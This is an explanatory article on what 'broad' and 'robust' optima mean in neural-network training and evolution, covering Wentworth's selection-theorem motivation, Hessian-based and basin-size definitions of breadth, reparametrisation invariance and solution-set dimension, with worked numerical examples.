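# What counts as a broad or robust optimum, and which arguments about learned systems depend on the answer

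## What do people mean by a broad or a robust optimum, and what is missing?

A broad optimum is a solution that still works reasonably well after small changes to its own settings, while a robust optimum is one that still works after small changes to its environment. Discussions of machine learning and biological evolution use both terms to describe the kind of solution that a long process of trial and adjustment tends to reach. Some researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people intend, hope to infer from these two properties what trained systems are like inside, such as whether they consist of separable parts or pursue goals.

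The behaviour of a neural network depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters. Their values define a point in parameter space, which has one dimension for each parameter. Training compares the network's outputs with the desired outputs on a set of examples and combines the errors into a single number, the loss. Gradient descent finds the direction in which the loss falls fastest from the current point, takes a small step that way, and repeats. Engineers mostly use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the direction at each step from a random sample of the examples. If all goes well, the process ends at or near an optimum, a point where no small change to the parameters lowers the loss.

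Natural selection loosely fits the same description. The genome corresponds to the parameters, mutations to the steps, and fitness with its sign reversed to the loss. Mutations don't depend on the slope, and a population occupies many points at once, but the parallel is close enough that people carry arguments from one field to the other.

Suppose a model has a single parameter w, between 0 and 10, and its loss at each point is the lower of (w − 3)² and 100(w − 8)². The loss curve has a wide valley with its floor at w = 3 and a narrow valley with its floor at w = 8, and the loss is zero at both floors. Moving 0.1 away from w = 3 raises the loss to 0.01, while moving the same distance from w = 8 raises it to 1. Most people would call w = 3 the broad optimum, although by loss alone the two are equally good.

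The ridge between the valleys lies at about w = 7.55. Gradient descent with very small steps ends at w = 3 from every starting point left of the ridge and at w = 8 from every starting point right of it. The set of starting points that lead to an optimum is its basin of attraction.

### Why "it is optimal" settles so little

Real networks usually have far more than two solutions. Suppose a small model predicts y as a + bx, and we train it on one example, x = 1 and y = 2. Every pair of values a and b that add up to 2 gives zero loss. One such solution, a = 2 and b = 0, predicts 2 for any input, while another, a = 0 and b = 2, doubles its input, so at x = 10 they predict 2 and 20. A large network has much more of this freedom because its parameters often outnumber the constraints that the training examples impose.

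So we can know that training found an optimum without knowing which one, and the solutions may behave quite differently on new inputs. In the tiny model, the starting point determines which solution training finds. Gradient descent from a = b = 0 changes both numbers by equal amounts and stops at a = b = 1. Inductive bias is whatever makes a learning process favour some solutions over others that fit the training data equally well. A preference for broad optima would be one such bias, but it would not always be enough to single out a solution. In the tiny model, the loss rises equally steeply around every point on the line a + b = 2, so all the solutions are equally broad.

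### Two accounts of "broad"

The alignment researcher John Wentworth gave the definitions that prompted this question in *What Selection Theorems Do We Expect/Want?* (October 2021). He called an optimum broad if it is "not too sensitive to parameter values" and robust if it is "not too sensitive to the environment distribution". In biological terms, an organism is at a broad optimum if most small mutations barely reduce its fitness. It is at a robust optimum if its fitness would not fall sharply after a small but permanent change in its surroundings.

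The tiny model also illustrates robustness. Suppose the true rule in the environment is y = 2x, and the inputs shift permanently from 1 to 1.1. The model with a = 0 and b = 2 still makes no error. The model with a = b = 1 predicts 2.1 instead of 2.2, a squared error of 0.01, and the model that always predicts 2 has a squared error of 0.04. The three solutions therefore differ in robustness even though they are equally broad. Whether breadth and robustness are correlated in realistic systems is disputed, and a later section discusses this.

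Wentworth expected selection to find broad optima because natural selection cannot reach a design, however fit, if everything near it in mutation space has low fitness. He thought the same held for gradient descent. He expected the optima to be robust because real selection processes work with finite samples from the environment, and the noise in those samples should push them towards solutions that do not depend on the details of any one sample.

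Two months later, in *The Plan* (December 2021), an overview of his research priorities, Wentworth described broad optima differently, as those "whose basins fill a lot of parameter/genome space". Insensitivity to parameter values depends only on the landscape near the optimum, while the size of a basin depends on the whole landscape. The two valleys from before show how much these measures can differ if the line extends to 20 instead of 10 and the two formulas stay the same.

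| | Wide valley (floor at 3) | Narrow valley (floor at 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Loss after a shift of 0.1 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Length of the stretch with loss below 0.25 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Length of the basin, line from 0 to 10 | about 7.5 | about 2.5 |
| Length of the basin, line from 0 to 20 | about 7.5 | about 12.5 |

On the longer line, the narrow valley has the larger basin because the whole slope to its right leads down into it. Both valley floors are unchanged. The broad optimum is the one at 3 under the October definition and the one at 8 under the December wording.

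Wentworth's reachability argument fits the December wording better. A search process needs a way down to the optimum from a good share of its possible starting points, and a large basin provides this. A flat floor is neither necessary nor sufficient for it. Another argument favors flat floors, because a process that keeps making random changes after it reaches an optimum, as mutation does, will keep moving away from a sharp one. But Wentworth's post was about reaching an optimum, not staying there.

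A basin also depends on the search process. Suppose gradient descent takes larger steps, each 0.05 times the slope, and starts at w = 8.1, just beside the narrow floor. The slope there is 20, so the first step has length 1 and lands at 7.1, across the ridge, and later steps descend to 3. With small steps, the same starting point belongs to the narrow floor's basin. A definition of breadth based on basins therefore has to specify the search process.

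### What the two terms were for

Wentworth wanted broad and robust optima for a larger project, which he had introduced in *Selection Theorems* (September 2021), a few days before the October post. He used "selection theorem" to mean a result about what kinds of agent a selection process will produce in some broad class of environments. The process may be natural selection, the training of a neural network or competition for profit. He described a kind of agent by its "type signature", a term borrowed from programming. It covers the agent's main components, what passes between them and the environment, and how this abstract description relates to the underlying physical or computational system.

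His usual example is the coherence theorems. A strategy is dominated if some other strategy does at least as well in every case and better in at least one. The theorems show that any undominated strategy is equivalent to maximising expected utility, with a utility function over the outcomes of bets and a probability distribution that the agent updates on evidence. If the agent has internal state, such as a memory of where it has been, the undominated strategies are instead efficient compromises between several utility functions.

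Theorems like these show that anything of another form is suboptimal, but they concern only behaviour. A system that looks up every answer in an enormous table can behave identically to one that works out its answers by planning, and a theorem about optimal behaviour then covers both. Wentworth was most interested in whether an evolved agent has separate internal modules for its model of the world, its goals and its search for good actions. His Gooder Regulator Theorem does bear on architecture, since under its assumptions a system must store information until it makes a decision. But by his own account, the theorem relies on a somewhat artificial information bottleneck and includes no selection process.

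This is why he expected only a little more from results about optimality and thought the key theorems would come from "characterizing broad and robust optima". The table and the planner may perform equally well but differ in how many mutations they tolerate or how well they cope with a changed world. If search processes favour systems that do well on those measures, a theorem could establish something about structure that optimality alone does not. *The Plan* makes the stronger claim that real search finds broad and robust optima, and that this accounts for most of the gap between what theory explains about agents and what agents consistently look like in practice.

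A later reviewer of *Selection Theorems* compared the hoped-for results to a classic theorem of computer science. Any algorithm that sorts a list of n items by comparing pairs of them needs, in the worst case, a number of comparisons that grows at least as fast as n log n, whatever the hardware or programming language. The reviewer hoped for guarantees about AI systems that would likewise hold across changes in architecture and training method. On that reading, a selection theorem depends only on what the optimisation process optimises for, not on the details of the process. This is hard to reconcile with breadth as basin size, because the size of a basin changes with the process, as the example of the larger steps shows. A theorem about broad optima in this sense would have to include at least some facts about the search.

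### Four properties and the missing arguments

*The Plan* names four properties that informal arguments derive from breadth and robustness: modularity, good generalisation, information compression and goal-directedness. A trained or evolved system is modular if it divides into parts that interact through narrow interfaces, as organs do in a body. It generalises well if it performs well on cases it did not encounter during selection, and it compresses information if it keeps a short summary of its inputs instead of the raw detail.

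The support for the four is uneven. The October post sketches several arguments for modularity, including a calculation with the determinant of the loss's second derivatives that the next section examines. It also sketches an argument that agents which search for good actions are more likely in variable environments, but this relies on robustness, not breadth. Generalisation, also on the list, usually means doing well on new cases from the same distribution in machine learning, and that needs an argument. If it instead means doing well when the distribution shifts a little, a robust optimum has it by definition.

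Wentworth wrote, "We don't have good formalizations of those arguments", and added that engineers would need such formalisations before they could make proper use of the four properties. He wanted them for the sake of "gears-level" understanding, meaning knowledge of the mechanism that produces a result rather than a record of when the result tends to occur.

Wentworth's example was modularity in neural networks. A researcher could train many networks with different architectures on different tasks, compute some proxy for modularity in each, and fit a curve to the results. The curve would probably work well until engineers built a network unlike any in the sample, which they often do. Someone who knew why modularity arises could apply the reasoning to the new system, and could also design systems to exploit it. For such questions, Wentworth expected the explanation to look like a proof, or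 at least an informal mathematical argument. It would show that modularity appears in some broad class of evolved systems, state the necessary conditions, and explain why they are necessary, so that others could adapt the argument when the conditions change.

By that standard, the arguments of 2021 lack more than a final step. Their premise uses the word "broad", which has at least two meanings that can rank the same two optima in opposite orders. Their conclusions use terms such as "modular" and "goal-directed", which also need definitions. To connect the premise to the conclusions, the arguments also need the claim that actual search processes, with their particular steps and starting points, favour optima that are broad in the chosen sense.

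### How Wentworth's view has changed

Wentworth has revisited *The Plan* in yearly updates. The 2022 update leaves out broad and robust optima and concentrates on natural abstraction, the hypothesis that many different minds trained in the same environment will arrive at the same internal concepts. His view changed in the 2023 update, where he described selection theorems as his earlier framing of the problem. His best guess was now that singular learning theory had the right conceptual picture. Singular learning theory is a branch of statistics that deals with models in which many parameter settings give the same behaviour. It measures breadth by how quickly the volume of low-loss parameters shrinks as the permitted loss is lowered. The exponent of that shrinkage is the learning coefficient, also known as the RLCT.

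He was not sure that the coefficient was the right quantity, and had not worked with it enough to know. He knew it mainly as a generalisation of the Bayesian information criterion, an older formula for comparing statistical models, which he considered a poor approximation. But the older formula fails mostly when there are many parameters, and that is where the newer theory should do best.

By the 2025 update, his endorsement had become more guarded. He wrote that singular learning theory "or something like it" was probably a necessary foundation, but that it did not directly answer his central question of how a network comes to represent structure in the environment. He said that side of the research was still wide open.

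A commenter on the update objected that the theory in its basic form models Bayesian learning, which in effect weighs up every point in parameter space, whereas SGD and evolution use information only from the neighbourhoods they pass through. Suppose a solution has 1,000 internal pieces that are useless until all are in place. The number of steps a local search needs then grows like e^(1000c), for some constant c, which is no better than wandering at random. If the same solution can be built in chunks that each lower the loss, and the largest chunk has 50 pieces, the number grows only like e^(50c). On this view, which the commenter had neither worked out in full nor tested, the time needed to find a solution depends mostly on the width of the passages into its region of low loss, and training may never reach a large region behind a narrow passage.

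## Can the curvature at an optimum define breadth?

Wentworth's October definition of breadth, low sensitivity to parameter values, concerns the landscape close to an optimum. The second derivative measures how sharply a curve bends there. At their lowest points, the wide valley (w − 3)² has a second derivative of 2, and the narrow valley 100(w − 8)² has one of 200. If a larger second derivative always meant a narrower optimum, breadth would have an exact, computable definition.

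### From curvature to volume

The Hessian H of a model's loss is the n-by-n matrix of second derivatives for every pair of the model's n parameters. Each diagonal entry gives the curvature of the loss when one parameter changes alone. The other entries are interaction terms, which give how much changing one parameter alters the slope with respect to another.

At an optimum, the slope of the loss is zero in every direction, so changing the parameters by small amounts δ₁, ..., δₙ raises the loss by approximately ½ΣHᵢⱼδᵢδⱼ. The sum runs over all pairs i and j, and Hᵢⱼ is the second derivative of the loss with respect to parameters i and j. This approximation treats the landscape around the optimum as a smooth quadratic bowl.

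The bowl has n perpendicular axes, and the curvatures along them are the eigenvalues of the Hessian. A move of length x along an axis with eigenvalue λ raises the loss by ½λx², so the rise reaches ε at a distance of √(2ε/λ). The parameter settings that keep the rise below ε therefore fill an ellipsoid with these distances as its half-lengths. Multiplying the n half-lengths gives (2ε)^(n/2) divided by the square root of the product of the eigenvalues. That product is the determinant of the Hessian, so

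volume ≈ Vₙ · (2ε)^(n/2) / √(det H),

where Vₙ is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in n dimensions. For one parameter and ε = 0.25, the formula gives lengths of 1 and 0.1 for the two valleys, which agrees with the earlier table. It only works if every eigenvalue is positive, in which case the minimum is non-degenerate.

Researchers also use two simpler numbers, the largest eigenvalue and the trace, which is the sum of the eigenvalues. These can rank optima differently than the determinant does. Suppose one optimum has eigenvalues 10 and 0.1, and another has eigenvalues 2 and 2. The first is sharper by its largest eigenvalue and by its trace (10.1 against 4). But its determinant is 1 against 4, so its region of low loss has twice the area. A definition of breadth based on the Hessian therefore has to specify which number it uses.

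### Wentworth's sign error

In the October post, Wentworth used the determinant to argue that broad optima should be modular. For two parameters, the determinant is H₁₁H₂₂ − H₁₂², which falls as the interaction term H₁₂ grows. He took a large determinant to indicate a broad peak and concluded that, all else equal, the peak is broadest when the interaction is small. Parameters in separate modules interact little, so by this argument modular optima would be broader.

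The volume formula gives the opposite result. Lucius Bushnaq, a commenter, pointed out that in one dimension Wentworth's measure would treat a peak with a larger second derivative as broader, which seemed "exactly false". He also got the reverse of Wentworth's result when he used a Taylor series, the expansion that underlies the quadratic approximation. Wentworth replied that it was "embarrassingly plausible" that he had made a sign error and that the whole argument was wrong. He had pictured broad peaks as roughly circular, and long, narrow peaks as having low volume and a low determinant.

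A two-parameter example shows that Wentworth's picture is wrong about the area. Suppose both diagonal entries are 1. Without interaction, the determinant is 1 and the region of low loss is a circle. An interaction term of 0.9 cuts the determinant to 1 − 0.81 = 0.19 and makes the area about 2.3 times as large (1/√0.19). The eigenvalues are now 1.9 and 0.1. Raising both parameters together increases the loss more than before, but raising one while lowering the other increases it very little, because the two changes nearly cancel. The region is long and narrow and the determinant is low, as Wentworth imagined, but the area is larger than the circle's.

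The same holds in any number of dimensions. By Hadamard's inequality, the determinant of a Hessian with positive eigenvalues is at most the product of its diagonal entries, and equals it only if all the interactions are zero. So interactions always enlarge the region when the diagonal is fixed.

Wentworth also suspected that the diagonal entries were "exactly the wrong things to keep fixed". Another commenter proposed using the inverse of the Hessian instead. For a bell curve, this inverse corresponds to the covariance matrix, whose determinant is large when the peak is broad. If the diagonal entries of the inverse stay at 1 and its off-diagonal entry rises from 0 to 0.9, the area shrinks to √0.19, or about 0.44, of its original size. With this change, Wentworth's original conclusion holds.

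The diagonal of the Hessian determines how far each parameter can move while the others stay put, and the diagonal of its inverse determines how far each can move if the others adjust to compensate. If the Hessian's diagonal is held fixed, interactions open up room for compensating changes. If the inverse's diagonal is held fixed, each parameter's total range stays the same and interactions confine the parameters to a diagonal strip within it. If the eigenvalues are held fixed, interactions only rotate the ellipse.

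| What stays fixed | What interaction does to the area |
|---|---|
| Range of each parameter when it moves alone | Enlarges it (2.3 times at 0.9) |
| Range of each parameter when the others compensate | Shrinks it (to 0.44 at 0.9) |
| Eigenvalues of the Hessian | Nothing |

So "all else equal" is ambiguous unless we specify which quantities stay equal. That depends on how each parameter's sensitivity changes when training or evolution couples two parts of a system, and we can't work that out from algebra. The inverse-Hessian repair would make the argument work if selection tended to preserve each parameter's total range, but the commenter gave no reason to expect that.

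### Optima with no curvature

The volume formula divides by zero when any eigenvalue is zero. For a single parameter w, the losses w⁴ and w⁶ both have their minimum at w = 0, with a second derivative of zero there. But the interval with loss below one millionth is 0.063 long for w⁴ and 0.2 long for w⁶. A commenter on the forum post *Why I stopped being into basin broadness* made this point for losses of the form w^(2k). The second derivative at the minimum is zero for every k from 2 upwards, while the optimum becomes broader as k grows. The learning coefficient distinguishes these cases, as the section on singular learning theory explains.

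The w⁴ example is relevant to neural networks because large networks generally have degenerate minima too. The model from the previous section, a + bx with one example at x = 1 and y = 2, has the loss (a + b − 2)². Its Hessian has eigenvalues 4 and 0, and the zero corresponds to the direction along the line of solutions. More generally, when a model with one output fits its training examples exactly under squared error, each example contributes curvature in only one direction of parameter space. The Hessian of such a network with a million parameters and 10,000 examples therefore has at least 990,000 zero eigenvalues at that solution.

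Sagun, Evci and colleagues (2017), in *Empirical Analysis of the Hessian of Over-Parametrized Neural Networks*, gave a version of this counting argument and computed exact Hessians for small networks. In a network with two hidden layers and about 5,000 parameters, almost all the eigenvalues at the end of training were near zero, and a few were much larger. When they trained networks to classify points from 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50 clusters, the number of large eigenvalues matched the number of classes. Some eigenvalues were still slightly negative when the loss had almost stopped falling, so training had not reached a true minimum. The determinant of such a Hessian is a product of thousands of numbers, almost all near zero and some negative, so it may have no real square root.

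The most obvious way to fix the formula is to discard the zero eigenvalues, but this produces odd rankings. An optimum with eigenvalues 1 and 0 then gets a determinant of 1. One with eigenvalues 1 and 0.0001 gets a determinant of 0.0001 and so counts as 100 times broader, even though it curves slightly in a direction where the first has no curvature.

Adding a small constant c to every eigenvalue works better. Weight decay, a common penalty on the squared size of the parameters, already has this effect. However, w⁴ and w⁶ then both have curvature c at w = 0, so the curvature still does not distinguish them. In a network with thousands of eigenvalues near zero, the measured breadth also depends heavily on c.

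### One function at many sharpnesses

Even where curvature is informative, it may describe the parameters more than the model. Suppose a model computes abx and is trained on a single example, x = 1 and y = 1. The loss is (ab − 1)², and every pair with ab = 1 is a solution. At such a pair, the second derivatives are 2b² for a and 2a² for b, and the mixed derivative is 2, so the Hessian has eigenvalues 0 and 2(a² + b²).

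The largest curvature is therefore 4 at a = b = 1 and 200.02 at a = 10 and b = 0.1. Both settings multiply every input by 1, so they define the same function. They differ only in how the loss responds to a change in the parameters. A shift of 0.01 in b moves the product ab by 0.01 at the first setting and by 0.1 at the second. At a = 100 and b = 0.01, the largest curvature is about 20,000, and it grows without limit as a increases with b = 1/a.

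Real networks have this freedom too. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) showed this for networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Multiplying all the weights of one layer by a positive number α and dividing those of the next layer by α leaves the network's output unchanged for every input. It also divides the curvatures in the first layer by α² and multiplies those in the second by α². The paper proved that at any minimum with a nonzero Hessian, such rescaling can make the Hessian's largest eigenvalue and trace arbitrarily large. In deep networks it can often make many eigenvalues large at once, so a measure that ignores a few sharp directions still has this problem.

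Some measures of sharpness don't use second derivatives. One is the largest rise in loss within a fixed distance of the minimum. To show that this measure can be manipulated, Dinh and colleagues shrank the first layer's weights until their norm was no larger than that distance. A move within the distance can then set the whole layer to zero, which makes the network give the same output for every input. They found no similar way to manipulate a variant that searches only a random subspace around the minimum.

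The volume of the connected region with low loss fails in the opposite way. In these networks it is infinite around every minimum, so by this measure all minima are equally flat. In the example, the strip around the solutions where the loss stays below ε has a width of 2√ε/a. The strip narrows as a grows but never ends, and its area between a = 1 and a = A is 2√ε · ln A, which grows without limit as A increases.

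Rescaling a network moves it to another point in the same parameter space. One can also leave the network where it is and relabel the points, as when a map switches from miles to kilometres. In the two-valley example, we can replace w with a new parameter v that changes ten times as fast as w near w = 8 and at the same rate as w elsewhere, with a smooth transition. The curvature of the narrow valley then drops from 200 to 2, the same as that of the wide one. Engineers make such changes for practical reasons. Weight normalisation, for instance, describes each group of weights by a length and a direction. Both operations are called reparametrisation because they describe the same functions with different parameters, but they require different corrections to a curvature-based definition of breadth.

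Flatter minima had tended to generalise better in experiments, and Dinh and colleagues did not deny this. Their result rules out the simple explanation that a solution generalises because it is flat, since every flat solution has a sharp equivalent that generalises equally well. The correlation could still be real if training rarely ends at the sharp equivalents.

### Why gradient descent may care about coordinates

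How much this objection matters depends on what the measure is for. The settings (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) give the same prediction for every input, so a measure meant to predict generalisation from the solution itself must be the same for both. But gradient descent behaves differently at the two points, so a measure meant to predict where it ends can differ between them.

Near a minimum, each step of gradient descent multiplies the distance from the minimum along an axis by 1 − ηλ, where η is the step size (the factor applied to the slope) and λ is the Hessian eigenvalue for that axis. The distance shrinks only if ηλ is below 2, so the step size must be below 0.5 at (1, 1) but below about 0.01 at (10, 0.1). With η = 0.05, one step from a = 10 and b = 0.11 lowers b to 0.01 and the product from 1.1 to 0.1, which increases the error from 0.1 to 0.9. One step from a = 1 and b = 1.1, where the product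 is also 1.1, reduces the error to 0.08.

Gradient descent with this step size can therefore settle at the flat solution but not at the sharp one, although both compute the same function. Where it settles depends on the step size as well as the curvature. With very small steps, gradient descent that starts from a = 10 and b = 0 ends almost exactly at (10, 0.1), without drifting towards the flatter solution.

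Curvature also depends on the choice of coordinates. If an engineer replaced a and b with a single parameter p = ab, the loss would be (p − 1)², with a curvature of 2 at the solution. There would be only one solution, instead of a range of sharp and flat ones. A similar problem arises in evolution, where mutations come in certain sizes and kinds. We can learn little about how well an organism tolerates the mutations it actually undergoes from a description of the genome that makes typical mutations look tiny.

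This reply keeps curvature as a predictor of what search finds, but it creates a problem for arguments that use breadth twice. A common argument is that search finds broad optima and broad optima generalise, so search finds optima that generalise. Breadth may depend on the coordinates in the first premise, and probably should, but it must not in the second. The conclusion follows only if one measure of breadth makes both premises true, or if some further result connects a measure for search with a measure for generalisation.

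### Measures that survive a change of parameters

Work on sharpness measures that avoid the problem goes back at least to *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (2019). A simple way to remove the effect of rescaling is to measure relative changes. In the (ab − 1)² example, this means measuring how fast the loss rises when a or b changes by one per cent rather than by 0.01. Multiplying each second derivative by the two parameters it belongs to turns all four entries of the Hessian into 2, because ab = 1, so the largest curvature is 4 at every solution. The measure still depends on other choices about how to parameterize the model. If the same model is written as (c − 5)bx, with c = a + 5, the measure changes because one per cent of c is not one per cent of a.

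*The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization* (Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig, 2023) gives a general way to keep measures of curvature from changing with the coordinates. It attributes the problem to leaving out the metric, a rule that gives a length to every small change in the parameters. A matrix G represents the metric. People usually take G to be the identity matrix, which means ordinary distance, and then forget about it when they change coordinates. Kristiadi and colleagues replace the Hessian H with G⁻¹H and convert both G and H whenever the coordinates change. The determinant, trace and eigenvalues of G⁻¹H then stay the same.

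Stretching the narrow valley lowers its curvature from 200 to 2. But a unit step in v is a tenth of a unit in w, so G also falls, from 1 to 0.01, and the ratio of curvature to G is 200 in both descriptions.

Specifying a metric does not solve the problem of rescaling within one set of coordinates. With ordinary distance as the metric on a and b, the two settings still have curvatures of 4 and 200.02. Kristiadi and colleagues left such symmetries to future work and described their method as a guardrail against inconsistency, not as a better predictor of generalisation. The choice of metric is also free, since any matrix with positive eigenvalues will do. For predicting search, though, ordinary distance in the parameters is a natural candidate, because an engineer who runs plain gradient descent in those parameters has in effect chosen it as the metric.

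To predict generalisation, one could measure the length of a parameter change by how much it changes the model's outputs. Dinh and colleagues thought that a metric of this kind should in principle define flatness, but noted that it fails when some parameter changes leave the function unchanged. Those changes have length zero, so G has no inverse.

If the model fits its data exactly under squared error, the Hessian is proportional to the metric that measures changes in output on the training examples. Dividing one by the other, in the directions where this is possible, gives the same constant for every such solution. The resulting measure is invariant, but it can't show which solution is better. Even an invariant measure that does distinguish between solutions may fail to identify the better ones. Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To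 Achieve Better Generalization*, found settings in which some of the flattest models do not generalise, as discussed in a later section.

Symmetries such as rescaling need a different treatment, which forms a quotient space by counting all parameter settings connected by a symmetry as a single point. In the example, the quotient is the line with coordinate p = ab. Both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) are the same point on this line, so they cannot differ in sharpness.

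Transformers, the networks behind current language models, have much larger symmetries. In basic attention, which relates the words of a text to one another, two matrices Q and K affect the output only through the product QKᵀ. One can therefore multiply Q by any invertible matrix and undo the effect in K. If that matrix is 64 by 64, the symmetry has 4,096 free numbers, compared with one for rescaling a pair of layers. *A Link between Shock-wave Theory and Symmetry-reduced Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) cites work arguing that sharpness in transformers is meaningful only on a quotient of this kind.

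Miyagawa (2026), in *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization*, makes the most ambitious recent attempt to connect search with generalisation in this way. He measures flatness by the trace of the Hessian on the quotient, where a smaller trace means a flatter solution, and proves a chain of results for models that fit their training data exactly under squared error. If SGD is stable at a solution, meaning that a single step does not on average increase the squared distance from it, then the trace is at most 2B/η, where B is the batch size and η is the step size.

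A small trace in turn limits how strongly the output reacts to small changes in the input, because the first layer multiplies inputs by weights, so a small change to those weights affects the rest of the network much like a small change to the input. If the training examples also cover the range of likely inputs densely enough, a function that reacts weakly to small changes cannot make large errors on new cases.

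Miyagawa checked the bound on a network with 10 hidden units and 25 training examples, over 27 combinations of step size and sample size. The stability condition held in 11 of them, and all 11 satisfied the bound. These results support the theorem but are not evidence that stable networks generalise in practice. The bound also loosens quickly as sample size grows. At a step size of 0.1, it rises from 20 for single examples to 2,000 for samples of 100. The middle link, smoothness with respect to the input, depends on how one represents the input. Dinh and colleagues had already given this as a reason for caution.

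A larger gap is that the SGD in Miyagawa's theorem takes its steps on the quotient, while engineers run SGD on the raw parameters. The two would match if the movement on the quotient depended only on the current point there. *A Link between Shock-wave Theory and Symmetry-reduced Stochastic Gradient Descent* explicitly assumes a condition of this sort in its theorem on transformers and recommends verifying it before going further.

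The (ab − 1)² example violates it. A small step of ordinary gradient descent changes the product p = ab by about −2η(p − 1)(a² + b²), which depends on a and b separately. Near (10, 0.1), the product moves about 50 times as fast as it does near (1, 1).

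## Can breadth be defined by the dimension or volume of the set of solutions?

Zero eigenvalues make the determinant formula useless for large networks, but counting the flat directions they correspond to gives another possible definition of breadth. The solution set, which some sources call the Rashomon set, contains all the parameter settings that reach the lowest training loss. If breadth is the number of flat directions, an optimum is broad when the solution set around it has many dimensions.

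The definition comes with an argument about compression. A network that fits its training data has to store what it needs from the data in its parameters. If it uses few parameters to do this, the rest can vary without worsening the fit, so the solution set is large. So if search favours large solution sets, it favours networks that compress. *Broad Basins and Data Compression* (Gillen and colleagues, 2022) tries to make this argument precise, and reports eight days of work from a research sprint under Wentworth. Its simplest measure of how many parameters a network uses for storage is the total number of parameters minus the dimension of the solution set.

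Dimension has a clear advantage over curvature because it is the same in all coordinates. A smooth relabelling of the parameters can stretch a curve but can't turn it into a surface. The solutions of (ab − 1)² = 0 form a curve, which is one-dimensional at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1), although the largest curvature of (ab − 1)² differs between those points by a factor of about 50.

### How discarding information enlarges the solution set

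Hebbar (2022), in *Information Loss --> Basin flatness*, tried to work out which networks have high-dimensional solution sets. He considered a network with N parameters and one output, trained with squared error on k examples, where k is smaller than N.

The solution set has at least N − k dimensions, apart from exceptional cases, by the same count that gave the minimum number of zero eigenvalues. It has more than N − k only if some examples add no new constraint.

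To detect this, Hebbar used what he called behavioural gradients. The behavioural gradient for a training input is a list of N numbers, one for each parameter, showing how fast the output on that input changes as that parameter changes. (The gradient of the loss, by contrast, is zero at every solution.) The k behavioural gradients form the rows of a matrix J. The rank of J is the largest number of rows that can be chosen so that none is a linear combination of the others.

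A move along the solution set leaves all k outputs unchanged, so it must be perpendicular to every behavioural gradient. The gradients span as many dimensions as the rank of J, which leaves at most the remainder for the solution set:

dimension of the solution set ≤ N − rank(J).

If the network fits the data exactly, the Hessian of the summed squared error is 2JᵀJ, which has the same rank as J. The Hessian therefore has exactly N − rank(J) zero eigenvalues.

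Hebbar proposes that the rank is low because the network discards information that distinguishes its training inputs. Suppose several inputs produce identical activations at some layer. The rest of the network then processes them identically, so their behavioural gradients can differ only in the parameters before that layer. If there are M of those parameters, the gradients of these inputs span at most M + 1 dimensions, however many inputs there are. ReLUs add to the effect because a unit that outputs zero also has zero slope, so small changes to the weights that feed it do nothing.

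For example, suppose a model with parameters a, w and d computes a·ReLU(wx) + d and must output 1 for both x = 1 and x = 2. If w is negative, the unit outputs zero for both inputs, so the model fits whenever d = 1, whatever the value of a. If w is positive, the unit's outputs for the two inputs differ, so the model fits only if a = 0 and d = 1.

| | Solutions with w < 0 | Solutions with w > 0 |
|---|---|---|
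| Conditions | d = 1, any a | d = 1, a = 0 |
| Behavioural gradients (for a, w, d) | (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 1) | (w, 0, 1) and (2w, 0, 1) |
| Rank of J | 1 | 2 |
| Dimension of the solution set | 2 | 1 |
| Output for x = −1 | 1 + a·\|w\| | 1 |

Hebbar expected that, all else being equal, a solution set with more dimensions would attract a larger region of parameter space. Here it does, though not overwhelmingly. Suppose a and w start as independent draws from the same bell curve around zero, and gradient descent takes very small steps. It then reaches the half-plane or its edge from three quarters of the starting points, and the line from the other quarter. (While w is positive, a² − w² stays constant, so training ends on the line whenever w starts out larger than the size of a.)

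The last row of the table gives less reason to expect large solution sets to generalise. For x = −1, all the models on the line output 1, while the models on the half-plane can output any number. Whether a model belongs to the solution set depends only on its outputs for the training inputs, so a large set may contain models that disagree on every other input.

### Counting features and measuring their size

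Later in 2022, Lucius Bushnaq extended this account to the nonzero eigenvalues. In a model such as a + bx + c·cos(x), the behavioural gradient at input x is (1, x, cos x). Its entries are the functions that the model combines, which Bushnaq calls features. Each entry of the Hessian is proportional to a sum over the training inputs, such as Σ x·cos(x), which measures how much two features overlap on the data. Two features are orthogonal if this sum is zero.

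The eigenvectors of the Hessian correspond to combinations of features that do not overlap, and the eigenvalues measure the size of each combination. A zero eigenvalue means the network has fewer independent features than parameters. So near an exact solution, breadth depends on how many independent features the network has and how large they are. In a network with several layers, features from the earlier layers are multiplied in this calculation by the slopes of the later layers.

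Size matters because two features can be almost the same without being exactly dependent. On the training inputs 1 and −1, the model a + bx has the features 1 and x, which are orthogonal. The model a + b(1 + 0.1x) has the features 1 and 1 + 0.1x, which nearly coincide. J has rank 2 in both cases, so Hebbar's count doesn't distinguish the models, but the second model's region of low loss has ten times the area.

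However, the second model is the first in different coordinates, so the two can express exactly the same functions. The change of coordinates accounts for all of the difference in area. Bushnaq's version therefore makes finer distinctions than a count of dimensions, but unlike the count, it depends on the parametrisation.

### Becker-Kahn's objections

Spencer Becker-Kahn, who went through the mathematics of both accounts, pointed out that a low rank allows a large solution set but doesn't guarantee one. Suppose a model has two parameters, x and y, its output on the only training example is x² + y², and the target is zero. At x = y = 0 the behavioural gradient is zero, so the rank is 0 and the inequality allows up to two dimensions. But that point is the only solution, so the solution set has dimension 0, which is less than the usual N − k = 1.

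If J has full rank, a standard theorem guarantees a smooth solution set with exactly N − k dimensions. Otherwise there is no general rule, since any closed set, however irregular, is the zero set of some smooth function. Hebbar noted in his post that the inequality works in only one direction, though he thought a high dimension often followed.

Becker-Kahn also doubted that information loss explained low rank. If "information loss" means that the network fails to distinguish some inputs, then saying that information is lost is close to saying that J lacks full rank. Another commenter on the post said that dependent gradients sound more like redundant data than lost information.

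His broadest criticism was that the derivations use nothing specific to neural networks, such as layers, random initialisation or gradient descent, and so apply to almost any smooth function. He expected any substantial result about learning to need facts about such features. The counting argument also requires more parameters than constraints, and networks often train on too many examples to meet that condition.

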